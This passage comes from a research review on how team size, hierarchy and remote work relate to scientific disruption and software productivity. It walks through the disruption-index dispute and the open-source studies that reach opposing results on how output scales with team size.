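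Comparing papers by the same author rules out the explanation that small and large teams produce different work only because they attract different people, but it does not hold the project constant. A physicist might publish a speculative idea alone and then join fifty colleagues to measure a known quantity more precisely. Adding fifty people to the first project would not have turned it into the second.

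### The exception for computer science

The link between team size and disruption held in 90 percent of disciplines. Engineering and computer science were the only consistent exceptions. Wu and colleagues attribute these exceptions to missing data, because researchers in both fields publish mainly in conference proceedings and the Web of Science data include only journal articles. A computer science paper's score can therefore leave out many of the papers that cited it.

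Much of the most influential AI research is published at conferences, so this gap affects the field that matters most for forecasts about AI researchers. Among the journal articles on AI, fewer than 1 percent had more than six authors, which leaves little evidence about large teams. The data also end in 2014, three years before the transformer appeared.

The missing conference papers may fully explain the exception, or computer science teams may really behave differently. Wu and colleagues could not tell which without adding those papers. Their software results come from a closely related activity, but a "citation" there means that a main contributor to one project copied code from another project while working on the first. Also, 69 percent of the software projects had the maximum score of 1, so the score cannot distinguish among most of them. The study therefore provides much weaker evidence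 about AI research than about biology or physics.

### Why large teams might be conservative

One explanation is that large teams have more to lose. They need continuous funding to pay their members, so they need regular successes, and a failed project damages more reputations. John Walsh, who studies science and innovation, told The Conversation that small teams are more willing to take risks because less money and fewer careers are at stake.

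Wu and colleagues found some support for the role of funding. They examined 477,702 papers from 2004 to 2014 that acknowledged money from major government funders in the United States, Europe, China, Germany and Japan. Small teams with this funding were no more disruptive than large ones, so being small was evidently not enough to make a team take risks. Reviewers may prefer safe proposals, applicants may write safe proposals to suit them, or teams may feel bound by the plans they promised to follow. Agencies also choose which projects to fund, so the comparison can't show that the money changed anyone's behaviour.

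Evans told the University of Chicago's news office that funders should act like venture capitalists and support many small, largely unconnected efforts, most of which would fail. Owen-Smith, who co-invented the index, told The Scientist that science needs both small teams that take risks and large teams that strengthen existing ideas.

Another explanation is that small teams look for forgotten ideas while large ones crowd around popular topics, as Wu writes in *Small Teams Disrupt*, his account of the project. According to the preprint, ignorance of older work can't be the reason, since a large team has more people who might know it. But citing popular papers also pushes a team's DI towards zero through arithmetic alone, as in the example of the famous reference. Search habits may therefore affect the score more than they affect originality, and critics dispute whether the finding reflects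 real behaviour at all.

Group psychology may also contribute. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which people in large groups produced fewer ideas, remembered less of what they had learned and were more likely to reject outside views. Scientific American's *If You Want Creative Solutions, Keep Your Team Small* adds that members of large teams tend to look to leaders for direction. These explanations apply differently to copies of a model, which have no careers to protect but might still concentrate on popular topics.

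### Flat and hierarchical teams

If members of large teams mostly follow a few leaders, the division of responsibility may matter more than the number of people. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) studied this in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, using 89,575 statements from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE* in which authors reported who did what on each paper.

A team's "L-ratio" is the share of its authors who are leaders, meaning that they did work such as conceiving or designing the study, supervising others or writing the paper. Other authors had supporting roles, such as collecting data or commenting on drafts. A ten-person team with two leaders has an L-ratio of 0.2 and is fairly hierarchical, or "tall", while a team in which everyone leads has an L-ratio of 1 and is completely flat.

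Most papers have no such statements, so the researchers trained a model to predict authors' roles from information such as career length and earlier publications, and applied it to 16.4 million papers. The predicted L-ratios had a correlation of 0.66 with the real ones, so they captured less than half of the variation.

Flatter teams were more likely to combine topics in unusual ways and less likely to develop existing ideas. Their papers received fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty. The pattern remained when Xu and colleagues compared papers by the same person and adjusted for team size and career age. Leaders published more in hierarchical teams, while supporting authors published more in flat ones. A hierarchy can therefore benefit a team's leaders even if it makes the team's work less original.

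Part of the apparent effect of team size may come from hierarchy, since larger teams tend to have a smaller share of leaders. Xu and colleagues suggest that a large team could become more innovative without shrinking if more of its members did conceptual work. They also say that the cause of the pattern remains unclear. The kind of project may determine how the team is organized, because an open question may need several people to think about it, while a settled plan may need only one leader and many assistants.

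The L-ratio also depends on how a leader is defined. *Not Just Large* (2026), which applies the ratio to research in East Asia, notes that a stricter definition would include only authors who conceived and designed the experiments, and would exclude those who only helped write the paper.

A more recent analysis attributes more of a team's disruptiveness to its make-up than to its size. According to the blog post *Small teams disrupt?* (2026), Bili Zheng and Jianhua Hou examined more than 14 million papers in 19 disciplines and measured "synergy", their score for the costs and benefits of adding people to a team. They attribute 75 percent of the link between a team's composition and its disruptiveness to synergy. The best size varied by field, with medium-sized teams doing best in physics and single authors in the humanities. Their work is an unreviewed preprint that uses observational data,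 so it gives more reason to doubt that one team size is best than to trust the exact percentage.

### Remote teams

Distance makes communication within a team harder without necessarily making the team larger, so it is another way to study how teams work. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) compares teams whose members all worked in one city with teams spread over several, using 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020.

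Of the papers by teams in one city, 28 percent had a DI above zero, compared with 22 percent of papers by teams whose members were on average more than 600 kilometres apart. For patents, the figures were 67 and 55 percent.

Most of the gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences such as field, period, team size and the individual authors. After adjustment, 20.4 percent of papers by local teams were disruptive, compared with 19.5 percent of those by remote teams. For patents, the shares were 58.2 and 56.5 percent. The adjusted figures are not quite comparable with the unadjusted ones because they include remote teams less than 600 kilometres apart, but the remaining relative difference of 3 to 4 percent is small.

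The division of labor changed more. Lin and colleagues used the contribution statements to follow 21,373 scientists who had worked in both single-city and remote teams. These scientists helped conceive the research in 63 percent of cases when their team was in one city and 51 percent when it was remote. Their participation in writing fell from 60 to 49 percent, while their participation in experiments hardly changed, at 42 and 43 percent.

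Junior scientists seemed to lose most from remote collaboration. In remote teams, two authors conceived the research together 33 percent of the time when they had similar citation records, but only 23 percent of the time when one had about ten thousand times as many citations as the other. In local teams, the difference in citations had no clear effect, although the researchers note that many of those pairs may be students and their advisers.

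Lin and colleagues explain these results by the difficulty of sharing tacit knowledge, which people have but can't easily put into words. An early idea is harder to convey by email than instructions for a finished experimental design. International teams also tend to produce less novel research, and *Disentangling the collaboration premium* cites a similar explanation, that communication barriers may filter out risky ideas.

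However, the study has no data on conversations, and people may choose remote partners precisely when a project needs a technical service. It also leaves out conference papers, because different citation customs could make their scores hard to compare. Like the 2019 study, it therefore provides little evidence about computer science.

### What authorship records cannot show about adding a member

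A research manager deciding whether to add a tenth person wants to know how the same project would go with nine people and with ten. Authorship records only let us compare nine-person papers with ten-person papers, which usually come from different projects. Statistical adjustments can reduce the differences between those projects only in things that were recorded, such as the field or the author's identity. The records don't show how hard the question was or why the project needed a tenth person.

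Failed projects are also missing from the data. Wu and colleagues scored only works with at least one citation, and a third of the articles from 1954 to 2014 had none. If small teams take more risks, many of their failures may be among those uncited articles or may never have become articles. In that case, the results can exaggerate how well small teams do on average, even if their successes are more disruptive.

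A paper's author list is an imperfect record of who did the work. It may omit a technician who ran the equipment for a year and include a department head who read one draft. It also doesn't show when people joined, so a team that started with ten people looks the same as one that started with five and added five in the final month, which is the case Brooks wrote about.

The records also don't show how much work went into a paper. Suppose that ten researchers can each write one paper alone or write a single paper together. At the rates Wu and colleagues found, the ten solo papers would include 0.86 highly disruptive papers on average, while the joint paper would have a 1.4% chance of being highly disruptive. This roughly sixtyfold difference assumes that the joint paper takes as much total work as the ten solo papers. The difference would be smaller if the ten could write several joint papers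 with the same amount of work, and the comparison wouldn't apply if none of them could have done the project alone.

Wu and colleagues followed the pattern up to teams of a hundred, but 98 percent of the articles had between one and ten authors. A project team of a thousand would be well outside the range they studied.

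## Citation studies: the dispute over whether the finding is real

The claim that small teams are more disruptive rests mostly on the disruption index. Papers that cite more works tend to score lower on this index, whatever later researchers do with their ideas. If large teams write longer reference lists, that alone could produce the same pattern, and the 2019 study may partly have measured the length of the lists.

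### How a longer reference list lowers the score

In the earlier example, 80 later papers cite the focal paper, of which 60 cite none of its references and 20 cite at least one. Another 120 papers cite only the references, so the focal paper's DI is 0.20. Now suppose the same paper had a longer reference list.

Some of the 60 papers will happen to cite one of the added works too, so they move from N_F to N_B. If 15 of them do, the 80 citations split into 45 and 35. Other researchers also cite the added works without citing the focal paper, which raises N_R, say from 120 to 320. The DI is then

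(45 - 35)/(45 + 35 + 320) = 0.025,

an eighth of what it was, although the same 80 papers cite the same piece of research.

Moving the 15 papers alone would have lowered the score to 0.05, and adding the 200 papers alone would have lowered it to 0.10. Only moving papers from N_F to N_B can push a score below zero, and here that would take 21 papers.

In *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023) pointed out that this problem grows over time. The average paper cited 9 works in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. Teams grew over the same decades, so a study that mixes old and new papers will tend to give larger teams lower scores even if size makes no difference.

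Junming Huang and Yu Xie of Princeton University measured the effect of the length of a paper's reference list in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, an October 2026 preprint covering 47 million papers. The average DI fell steeply as lists grew longer, dropped below zero at about 11 references, reached its lowest point near 30 and then levelled off close to zero.

They also shuffled the citations at random, so that each paper kept almost the same number of references and citations but was linked to different papers. This removed any real information about disruption, yet the average score still fell by 0.0141 as lists grew longer, about 85 percent of the 0.0165 fall in the real data. The test shows that the index can fall a long way without any difference in disruption. It does not show that 85 percent of the real decline is an artifact, because shuffling leaves almost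 no papers in N_B. The shuffled scores therefore fell towards zero but never became negative, whereas the real scores did.

In 2011, the journal *PNAS* began letting authors publish longer articles online only, under the name PNAS Plus. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts* (2024), Petersen and his co-authors compared 18,644 PNAS Plus and standard articles. The longer articles cited 57 works on average and the standard ones 41, while team sizes and citation counts were nearly the same. The longer articles had disruption scores closer to zero, and the length of the reference list accounted for the whole difference. However, authors chose the format themselves, so the articles may have differed in other ways. Petersen and his co-authors also measured only each score's distance from zero, so their comparison can't show whether longer reference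 lists turn positive scores negative.

### Papers with no listed references

If a database lists no references for a paper, N_B and N_R are both zero, and a single citation to the paper gives it the highest possible score, 1. Research articles almost always cite something, so many records without references are probably errors or items such as editorials.

Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that records without references explain a different finding, the decline in disruption over time that Park, Leahey and Funk reported in *Nature* in 2023. These records are most common in the early years, so they make old science look unusually disruptive. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that a substantial decline remained when they used the critics' dataset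 and measure and excluded every work without references.

*Nature* published the critique and a reply on 12 August 2026. According to INSEAD, the business school that led the reply, the decline was still large and statistically significant. The critics' claim had become more modest by then. The published title was "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption", according to Holst's university in Brussels (VUB, 2026).

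Missing references could also make small teams look more disruptive, if they are more common in solo papers, but they can't explain the whole pattern. When Huang and Xie left out every paper with fewer than five references, the average DI still fell as teams grew.

Patent data have a related gap. Macher and colleagues, whose work Petersen and colleagues describe, found that records of early patents omit references to even older patents, because those fall outside the dataset. Once they restored the missing references, much of the apparent decline in patent disruption disappeared.

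### Whether larger teams cite more works

The length of reference lists can explain the advantage of small teams only if larger teams have longer lists. Huang and Xie estimate that each additional author is associated with 0.3 to 0.5 more references, after allowing for the decade of publication. But their supplement shows that in every period they studied, solo papers had longer lists on average than papers by teams of two to five. From the 1970s to the 1990s, solo authors also cited more works than teams of ten or more. These large teams had clearly longer lists in the 1950s and 1960s, when they were very rare, and again in the 2010s, when they averaged 43 references, compared with 36 for solo authors.

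The averages are inconclusive because many solo papers have very short reference lists and some have very long ones. Short lists matter most, since the DI falls fastest as the number of references rises from five to thirty. When Huang and Xie combined all decades, solo papers were more likely to have short lists than papers by teams of any larger size. Part of that difference may be due to age, because solo papers were more common in the decades when everyone cited less.

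However, age can't fully explain the original finding, because Evans and his co-authors had also found a negative link between team size and disruption within separate periods.

### Adjusting for references and citations

Petersen and his co-authors were the first in this exchange to find that the DI rises with team size. Their 2023 study used regression, which estimates how a score varies with one feature when other features stay the same. They analyzed 3 million papers from 1990 to 2009 with up to ten authors, and counted citations from the first five years after publication. Among papers from the same year with the same numbers of references and citations, they found that going from one author to ten raised the DI by about 0.01. Going from 5 references to 50 lowered it by about 0.06.

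A later study by Petersen and colleagues compared 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015 with others from the same journal and year. Teams of 25 scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher on disruption than teams of two, a difference they call noise. The published version, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025, *Journal of Informetrics*), reports that disruption falls slightly with team size among smaller teams and rises from eight authors upwards. These results suggest that team size hardly matters, so they give a manager little reason to prefer large teams.

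Adjusting for citations, which arrive after publication, can hide part of the effect of team size. If a team's size affects how often others cite its work, comparing only equally cited papers removes some of that effect.

### Waiting longer than five years

Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*. Lingfei Wu was the lead author of the 2019 study. They listed thirteen checks that the original study had made, which covered field, journal, topic, author and citation impact, among others, but not the length of the reference list. They then ran Petersen's regression on the same database and got the same positive slope when they counted five years of citations.

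The slope changed when they counted citations for longer. They used papers published between 1995 and 2019 and counted citations until 2020, which gave windows of 1 to 25 years. The turning point came at ten years, and with 20 or 25 years the slope was clearly negative. They attribute this to the late recognition of small teams' work. After five years, many of those papers have not yet attracted the citations that would show them to be disruptive.

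This is a strong reply to the argument about list length, because the regression still adjusted for references and citations. But the papers with 25 years of citations were from 1995 and those with five were from 2015, so changes in science between those years could also have altered the slope.

To rule that out, Lin, Li and Wu compared short and long windows for the same 676,831 papers from 2005 and found nearly identical results. They call the longer window twenty years, although the citation data for their other groups end in 2020, fifteen years after 2005. Even fifteen years would be long enough to pass the turning point they report.

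### Running the analysis 320 ways

The two sides had made different choices about data, citation windows, unusual papers and what to adjust for. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran the analysis with all 320 combinations of these choices and five versions of the index. They used 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005, mostly in the natural sciences and medicine, and kept only papers with at least ten references and complete reference data.

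Both sides' results replicated on the same papers. With the original study's analytical choices, each additional author lowered the score by 0.024 standard deviations, and with Petersen's choices each one raised it by 0.006. Of the 320 analyses, 222 gave a statistically significant negative slope, 38 a significant positive one and 60 no significant slope.

The citation window mattered little. Counting citations until 2023 instead of for five years moved the average slope by 0.0017 in the positive direction, the opposite of what Lin, Li and Wu had found. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because Leibel and Bornmann averaged over many kinds of analysis, while Lin, Li and Wu tested particular regressions. Still, the window seems unlikely to be the main source of the disagreement.

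Other choices made more difference. Comparing papers by the same author lowered the slope by 0.0075, while adjusting for citation counts raised it by 0.0049. But in the 2017 preprint by Evans and his co-authors, the same-author comparison weakened the negative slope by a third, so the effect of that choice depends on the sample.

The definition of disruption affected the result as much as any other factor. In the standard index, a later paper counts toward N_B if it cites the focal paper and at least one of its references. A stricter version requires at least five, since a single shared reference may mean little. The stricter version raised the slope by 0.0077.

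Adjusting for the number of references changed the estimate by only 0.0013. This seems hard to reconcile with the view that the length of reference lists explains the finding, but the sample had no papers with fewer than ten references, and the disruption index changes most among papers with short lists.

Leibel and Bornmann then kept only the 60 combinations they considered sound. All of these compared papers by the same author, adjusted for citations and used a window of at least ten years. The slopes were negative and statistically significant in 58 of them, but tiny. On average, a team of seven scored about 5 percent of a standard deviation lower than a team of two. The gap between a typical author and one in the most disruptive tenth was six times as large. Leibel and Bornmann concluded that, for practical purposes, small and large teams contribute about equally to disruptive work.

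They left open whether to adjust for the number of references, so their 60 combinations include both options. A reference list can be short because the idea is new and there may be little earlier work to cite. For example, the physicist Jorge Hirsch cited only six works in the paper that introduced the h-index, a measure of a researcher's output and impact that started a new line of research. Citation data alone can't show whether small teams write short lists because their ideas have few predecessors or only because fewer people add favourite papers. In the first case, adjusting for list length removes part of the real difference, while in the second, failing to adjust creates a false one.

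### Making the lists equally long

Huang and Xie deleted references at random from papers by larger teams until every team size had about the same mix of reference-list lengths as solo-authored papers. Then they recalculated the disruption index (DI).

Before the deletion, disruption fell with team size whether they counted citations for 2, 5, 10, 20 or 30 years or without a limit. Afterwards, it rose with team size in every case. They used papers published before 1990, so that each had 30 years of citations, and found similar results for samples that included later papers. Since the original slope was negative even with five years of citations, a short window alone can't have produced Petersen's positive result, and the adjustments must have played a part.

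The deletion may have overcorrected, however, because cutting a list of thirty references to three at random can remove the works that mattered most. Suppose a paper builds mainly on three earlier works and cites 27 others in passing. Deleting 27 of the 30 references at random has a 72 percent chance of removing all three important works. Later papers that cite both the paper and those works would then seem to cite the paper alone. A solo author who listed only those three works would keep them all and get a lower disruptiveness score for equally original research.

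Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes both which earlier works remain and how many, and they call the exercise a diagnostic test rather than evidence of cause and effect. The test shows that the direction of the slope is fragile, but it can't determine the true slope.

### The one-reference index

Huang and Xie designed an alternative that avoids deleting anything, the one-reference disruption index. It applies the DI formula to the focal paper and one of its references at a time, then averages the results.

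Suppose the paper with a DI of 0.20 has two references, A and B. Of the 80 papers that cite it, 20 also cite A and none cite B. Another 100 papers cite only A, and 20 cite only B. The score against A is (60 - 20)/180, or 0.22, and the score against B is 80/100, or 0.80, so the average is 0.51. A third reference like B would lower the DI to 0.18, because it adds 20 papers to N_R, but it would raise the average to 0.61.

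A longer reference list therefore no longer lowers the score automatically. In the real data, however, the new index's average rises with the number of references over much of the range, which could favour teams with longer lists. Huang and Xie do not report whether larger teams still score higher than smaller teams with equally long lists.

Average disruption by the new measure rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors. The rise appears in health, life, physical and social sciences, and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. But a note in the supplement gives the total rise as 0.019, about a third of the 0.06 difference between those averages, and the preprint does not explain the discrepancy. The standard deviation of scores across papers is about 0.15, so a rise of 0.06 would be a moderate effect and a rise of 0.019 a slight one.

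Huang and Xie tested the new index on papers that experts had recognized as important. They summarize the results with the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen recognized paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 1 means recognized papers always score higher, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means they usually score lower.

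| Recognized papers | Number | AUC of the DI | AUC of the one-reference index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computer science) | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Lasker Awards (medicine) | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| *Physical Review* Milestones (physics) | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| *Science* Breakthroughs of the Year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

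These differences are large, but they show that the new index is better at finding recognized work, which may not be the same as disruptive work. Wu and colleagues never claimed in their 2019 study that all great papers are disruptive. One of their two main examples, the Bose-Einstein experiment, contributed to a Nobel Prize despite its very low DI. A measure that ranks nearly all prize-winning papers as disruptive may miss the distinction that Wu and colleagues wanted to make.

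### Disruption or citations?

Prize-winning papers usually have many citations, and papers by larger teams tend to have more citations too. An index that rose with citations would therefore give both kinds of paper higher scores, whether or not they were more disruptive.

The one-reference index rises with citations in common cases. Suppose 100 other papers cite a reference, and one in ten of the papers citing the focal paper also cites it. If the focal paper has 10 citations, it scores (9 - 1)/110, or 0.07. With 1,000 citations, it scores (900 - 100)/1,100, or 0.73. In both cases, nine out of ten papers citing the focal paper don't cite the reference, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from the number of citations.

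The standard DI also moves further from zero as a paper gets more citations, but it can move in either direction. If later authors nearly always cite a famous paper together with at least one of its references, its score becomes more negative. This rarely happens with the one-reference index, because even a paper that builds closely on earlier work may share only a few citations with any single reference.

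Huang and Xie never compare large and small teams whose papers have the same number of citations, in the main text or the supplement, and they don't report how well a simple citation count would identify prize-winning papers. They do run that test on the number of references, which gives an AUC between 0.31 and 0.65, so the new index doesn't simply measure the length of the reference list. Until someone runs the same test on citation counts, the index's rise with team size could mean that larger teams are more disruptive or only that their papers are more popular.

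The 2019 study handled this better for its own index, because it divided papers into six groups by citation impact and found that small teams scored higher within those groups. If larger teams also scored higher on the one-reference index within such groups, the case against the 2019 finding would be much stronger.

The large-team advantage does not come from leaving out uncited papers. Among papers with usable records, 39 percent of solo-authored papers had no citations, compared with 14.5 percent of papers by teams of ten or more. Uncited papers would score zero, so including them would lower the average most for solo authors.

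Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, show that the disruption index (DI) can give conflicting scores to two papers that made the same discovery at the same time. Their alternative uses a neural network to compare the research a paper grew out of with the research that followed it, and separates Nobel Prize papers from others better than the DI does. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the index as a measure of innovation altogether. They were responding to a study in *Science* that used the index to connect the absence of mandatory retirement to an age-related decline in disruption.

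### Which claims about team size still stand

Nobody in this exchange disputes that papers by small teams have a higher average DI before adjustment, but the evidence no longer supports treating that as a large difference in originality. Among Leibel and Bornmann's sound estimates, the most negative was a decrease of 0.015 standard deviations per additional author, far too small to decide whether a project should have four members or eight. The opposite claim, that larger teams are more disruptive, has less support. It depends on a preprint from October 2026 whose main measure may partly reflect popularity.

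The result for remote teams is vulnerable too. Petersen and colleagues note that the study by Lin, Frey and Wu did not adjust for references or citations. One of the study's illustrations compared the 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which had two authors and six references, with the 2001 paper on the human genome, which had more than 200 authors and 452 references. A small difference in the length of reference lists could account for the adjusted gap between local and remote teams' papers, which was less than one percentage point. The finding that remote members take less part in conceiving research does not depend on the disruption index.

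The 2019 results on citation counts, the age of references and delayed recognition also avoid the problem, because they don't use the DI.

Huang and Xie analyzed only papers, so their work doesn't change the results for patents and software. There is still no good estimate of the effect of team size in AI research. Huang and Xie tested the new index partly on award-winning papers from twelve computer science conference series, but they report the effect of team size only for the physical sciences as a whole.

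## Measured output as human groups grow

Software repositories give a rough measure of how much work a team did, which citation records can't. A repository holds a project's code and a dated history of who changed what. Each recorded change, called a commit, can alter one character or hundreds of files. Researchers can use this history to compare a project's output when it had few contributors with its output when it had many.

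Most of these studies fit a curve in which output is proportional to n^β, where n is the number of people. Twice as many people produce twice as much if β is 1, 2.3 times as much if β is 1.2, and 1.7 times as much if β is 0.8. Some studies instead report the slope for output per person, which is β - 1. A negative slope means that each person produces less in a larger team, but the team as a whole still produces more if the slope is above -1.

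### Two opposite answers from open-source software

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, examined 164 open-source projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. They split each project's history into five-day periods and modeled the number of commits in a period as proportional to the number of active developers raised to a power β. The average β was about 4/3, so periods with twice as many active developers had about 2.5 times as many commits. For the Apache web server, β was 1.5, so they had about 2.8 times as many.

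They suggested two reasons. First, one person's change can prompt another, as when a developer spots a bug in a colleague's new code and fixes it. Second, a few people do most of the work on a typical project, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person. Klug and Bagrow (2016), in *Understanding the group dynamics and success of teams*, found the same concentration of work in about 150,000 online team projects, where larger teams also tended to be more successful. If prolific individuals explain the result, average output rises with group size without group members making each other more productive.

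The Apache data allow a rough check of the second reason. If the share of contributors with at least r commits falls in proportion to 1/r^μ, and μ is below 1, prolific individuals alone should produce a β of 1/μ. Sornette and colleagues estimated μ at 0.92 for Apache, which predicts a β of about 1.1. They measured 1.5, so something else must have raised the number of commits in busy periods.

Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2015), in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, reached the opposite conclusion. They studied 58 of the most frequently copied projects on GitHub, each with at least 50 developers over its history. Together, the projects contained 581,353 commits by 30,845 people. Because commits vary widely in size, they measured output by the number of characters developers added, deleted or replaced each week. They counted everyone who had committed in the previous 295 days as a team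 member, since people who stayed away longer had less than a 10 percent chance of returning.

Output per team member fell with a slope of -0.86, which gives a β of 0.14 for the whole team. A team twice as large therefore produced only about 10 percent more. Psychologists call this decline in individual output the Ringelmann effect, after a French agricultural engineer who observed it among people pulling a rope.

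### How the counting rules change the sign

The choice between counting commits and counting characters may not fully explain the disagreement. Scholtes and colleagues argued that commits overstate the output of large groups, because n active developers must make at least n commits. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, the reply by Maillart and Sornette (2016), showed that commits can still grow more slowly than the number of people. In their example, the most active developer makes ten commits and each further person makes fewer. Five people make 32 commits and 25 people make 86, so five times as many people make only 2.7 times as many commits.

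Their formula fails beyond 100 people because it would give the least active members less than one commit each. The minimum of one commit can therefore inflate the figures for very large groups, but it doesn't force β up to 1 in small ones. It also can't explain why the studies disagree, because Scholtes and colleagues also found a negative slope when they counted commits (-0.75, or a β of 0.25).

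The definition of a team member matters more. Sornette's team counted only people who committed code during the same five days. Suppose three developers are active in a normal week, but six are active before a release and each makes twice as many commits. Output quadruples while the number of people doubles, which gives a β of 2. The deadline caused both increases, and nobody became more productive by having more colleagues.

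Counting everyone from the past 295 days creates the opposite problem. Suppose ten regular developers each change 1,000 characters a week. Their project becomes popular, and ninety other people each correct a small mistake once a year. The team now has a hundred members, and output per member has dropped by about 90 percent, although the ten regulars work as much as before. Scholtes's team repeated the analysis without anyone who had committed only once, and the slope stayed negative, so people who made a single correction can't explain the whole decline.

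Scholtes's team counted these one-time contributors as team members in its main analysis and left them out only when choosing the 295-day limit. Maillart and Sornette objected that the team had ignored these people, who supposedly made 40 percent of all commits. That figure, which comes from the 2015 paper, is probably a share of contributors, not commits. If all 30,845 people had committed only once, they would have made about 5 percent of the total.

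The reply is stronger on project size. Of Sornette's 164 projects, 134 had fewer than 50 developers, while Scholtes's team had deliberately excluded projects that small. Maillart and Sornette limited their claim that output grows faster than the number of people to groups of no more than 30 to 50 working at the same time. Above that size, they said, output grows roughly in proportion to the number of people. They also objected to averages, which become unstable when a few people do most of the work.

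Gut and Goldman's *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) tested the explanation based on project size by applying each team's method to the other team's projects. Only three projects appeared in both original studies. The choice of projects explained part of the disagreement, but differences in how the teams measured and calculated their results explained more.

One of the original researchers confirmed by email that Sornette's data recorded files changed, not commits. This may be why Maillart and Sornette listed about 525 commits per contributor for their projects and only about 19 for Scholtes's. When output is counted in files, a single commit that renames something in 300 files can count for more than a month of ordinary work.

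Gut and Goldman could also reproduce Sornette's averages only by dropping every period in which the slope was not statistically significant. This removes slopes near zero, which are the strongest evidence against the claim. If three periods had slopes of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6, their average would be 0.9, meaning that output grows more slowly than the team. Without the 0.2, the average would be 1.25, meaning that output grows faster than the team.

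Scholtes's method was biased in the other direction, because the first few days of a project strongly affected its slope. A founder often begins by uploading a lot of finished code. The records then show a team of one with very high weekly output, and any later team looks unproductive by comparison.

### Projects of every size

The largest of these studies, *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022), began with a list of 125 million GitHub repositories and found that only about 1.4 percent were original, collaborative projects. The rest were mostly personal, inactive, very small or copies of other projects. The study then sampled from ten size bands so that the many small projects would not crowd out the large ones. The final sample had 201 projects with more than 100,000 developers in total, in teams of 2 to 1,711 people.

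They counted output and team members over the same 42-week periods and used eight measures of output, including commits, characters, lines of code and functions. The slope for output per person was negative for all eight, ranging from -0.20 for commits to -0.34 for tokens, the smallest meaningful units of code, so β was between 0.66 and 0.80.

| Study | Projects | Output measure | Who counts as a member | β | Output when the team doubles |
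|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues | 164 | Commits, apparently counted as files changed | Active in the same 5 days | 1.33 | 2.5 times |
| Scholtes and colleagues | 58 | Characters changed | Active in the past 295 days | 0.14 | 1.1 times |
| Scholtes and colleagues | 58 | Commits | Active in the past 295 days | 0.25 | 1.2 times |
| Gote and colleagues | 201 | Eight measures | Active in the same 42 weeks | 0.66 to 0.80 | 1.6 to 1.7 times |

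Gote's estimates are the most useful of these because the sample includes teams of every size and output and membership are measured over the same period. They also imply much smaller losses from team growth than the 2015 estimates, although Scholtes and both of his 2015 co-authors worked on the later study too. With a β of 0.7, a tenfold larger team does about five times as much, whereas a β of 0.14 would mean that most large projects waste people's work.

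Gote and colleagues emphasize a different estimate, that doubling a team lowers output per person by 22 to 30 percent. This estimate holds constant the number of colleagues whose code each member edits and the share of each member's edits made to other people's code. But people in larger teams tend to edit code by more colleagues, at least up to about 50 members, so doubling a team usually raises that number too. Without these adjustments, output per person falls by 13 to 21 percent.

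On two of the eight measures, output per person appeared highest in teams of 7 or 19. The peak disappeared after the adjustments, and the researchers warn against treating either number as an ideal size. Team size is a very poor predictor of output per person. By itself it explained at most 11 percent of the variation, and among small teams, the most productive had about 10,000 times the output per person of the least productive.

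Few outsiders can check these results in full, because extracting the data took more than a million hours of processor time. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) examined whether such findings depend on the software that researchers use to extract the data, but it had the resources to process only ten of the projects, and part of the original code for combining the data was missing.

### Editing other people's code

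Brooks blamed communication for much of the lost productivity in large teams. Code repositories show when one person changes a line that a colleague wrote, though they don't record meetings. Scholtes and colleagues used these changes to build a network of who had edited whose code, as a rough guide to who needed to coordinate with whom. If each person has more links as the team grows, the work is becoming harder to divide into separate parts.

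In Maillart and Sornette's sample of large projects, output per person fell fastest in Zend Framework 2, a toolkit for building websites, with a slope of -1.9. On that estimate, doubling the team would have cut its total output nearly in half. Its members also edited the code of more colleagues as the network grew, about three more for every hundred people added. Maillart and Sornette note in their summary that the projects with the steepest falls in output per person also had the networks that grew denser fastest.

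Gote and colleagues likewise found much lower output per person in teams where a larger share of edits changed other people's code. They cite similar evidence for individual developers from their earlier paper, *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019), which used data on more than 1.2 million commits by over 25,000 developers.

These results fit Brooks's explanation, but a project's age could produce the same pattern. Older projects tend to have more contributors and more existing code, and they often need careful repairs more than new features. A developer may spend a day reading a colleague's code and then change one line. The records would show low output and an edit to someone else's code, even though the developer might have done the same work in a team of three.

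These measures also don't show whether the work was useful. If one developer introduces a bug and another fixes it, the repository gains two commits but the program is no better. When larger teams create more of this repair work, their recorded output overstates what they achieve.

### Commercial projects and Brooks's law itself

Volunteers on open-source projects come and go as they please, so paid teams may behave differently. Scholtes and colleagues review the evidence on commercial software, most of which is consistent with the open-source results. Comstock and colleagues examined more than 4,000 industrial projects and found that doubling a team did not halve the time required. Maxwell and colleagues found lower productivity in larger teams across 99 European Space Agency projects.

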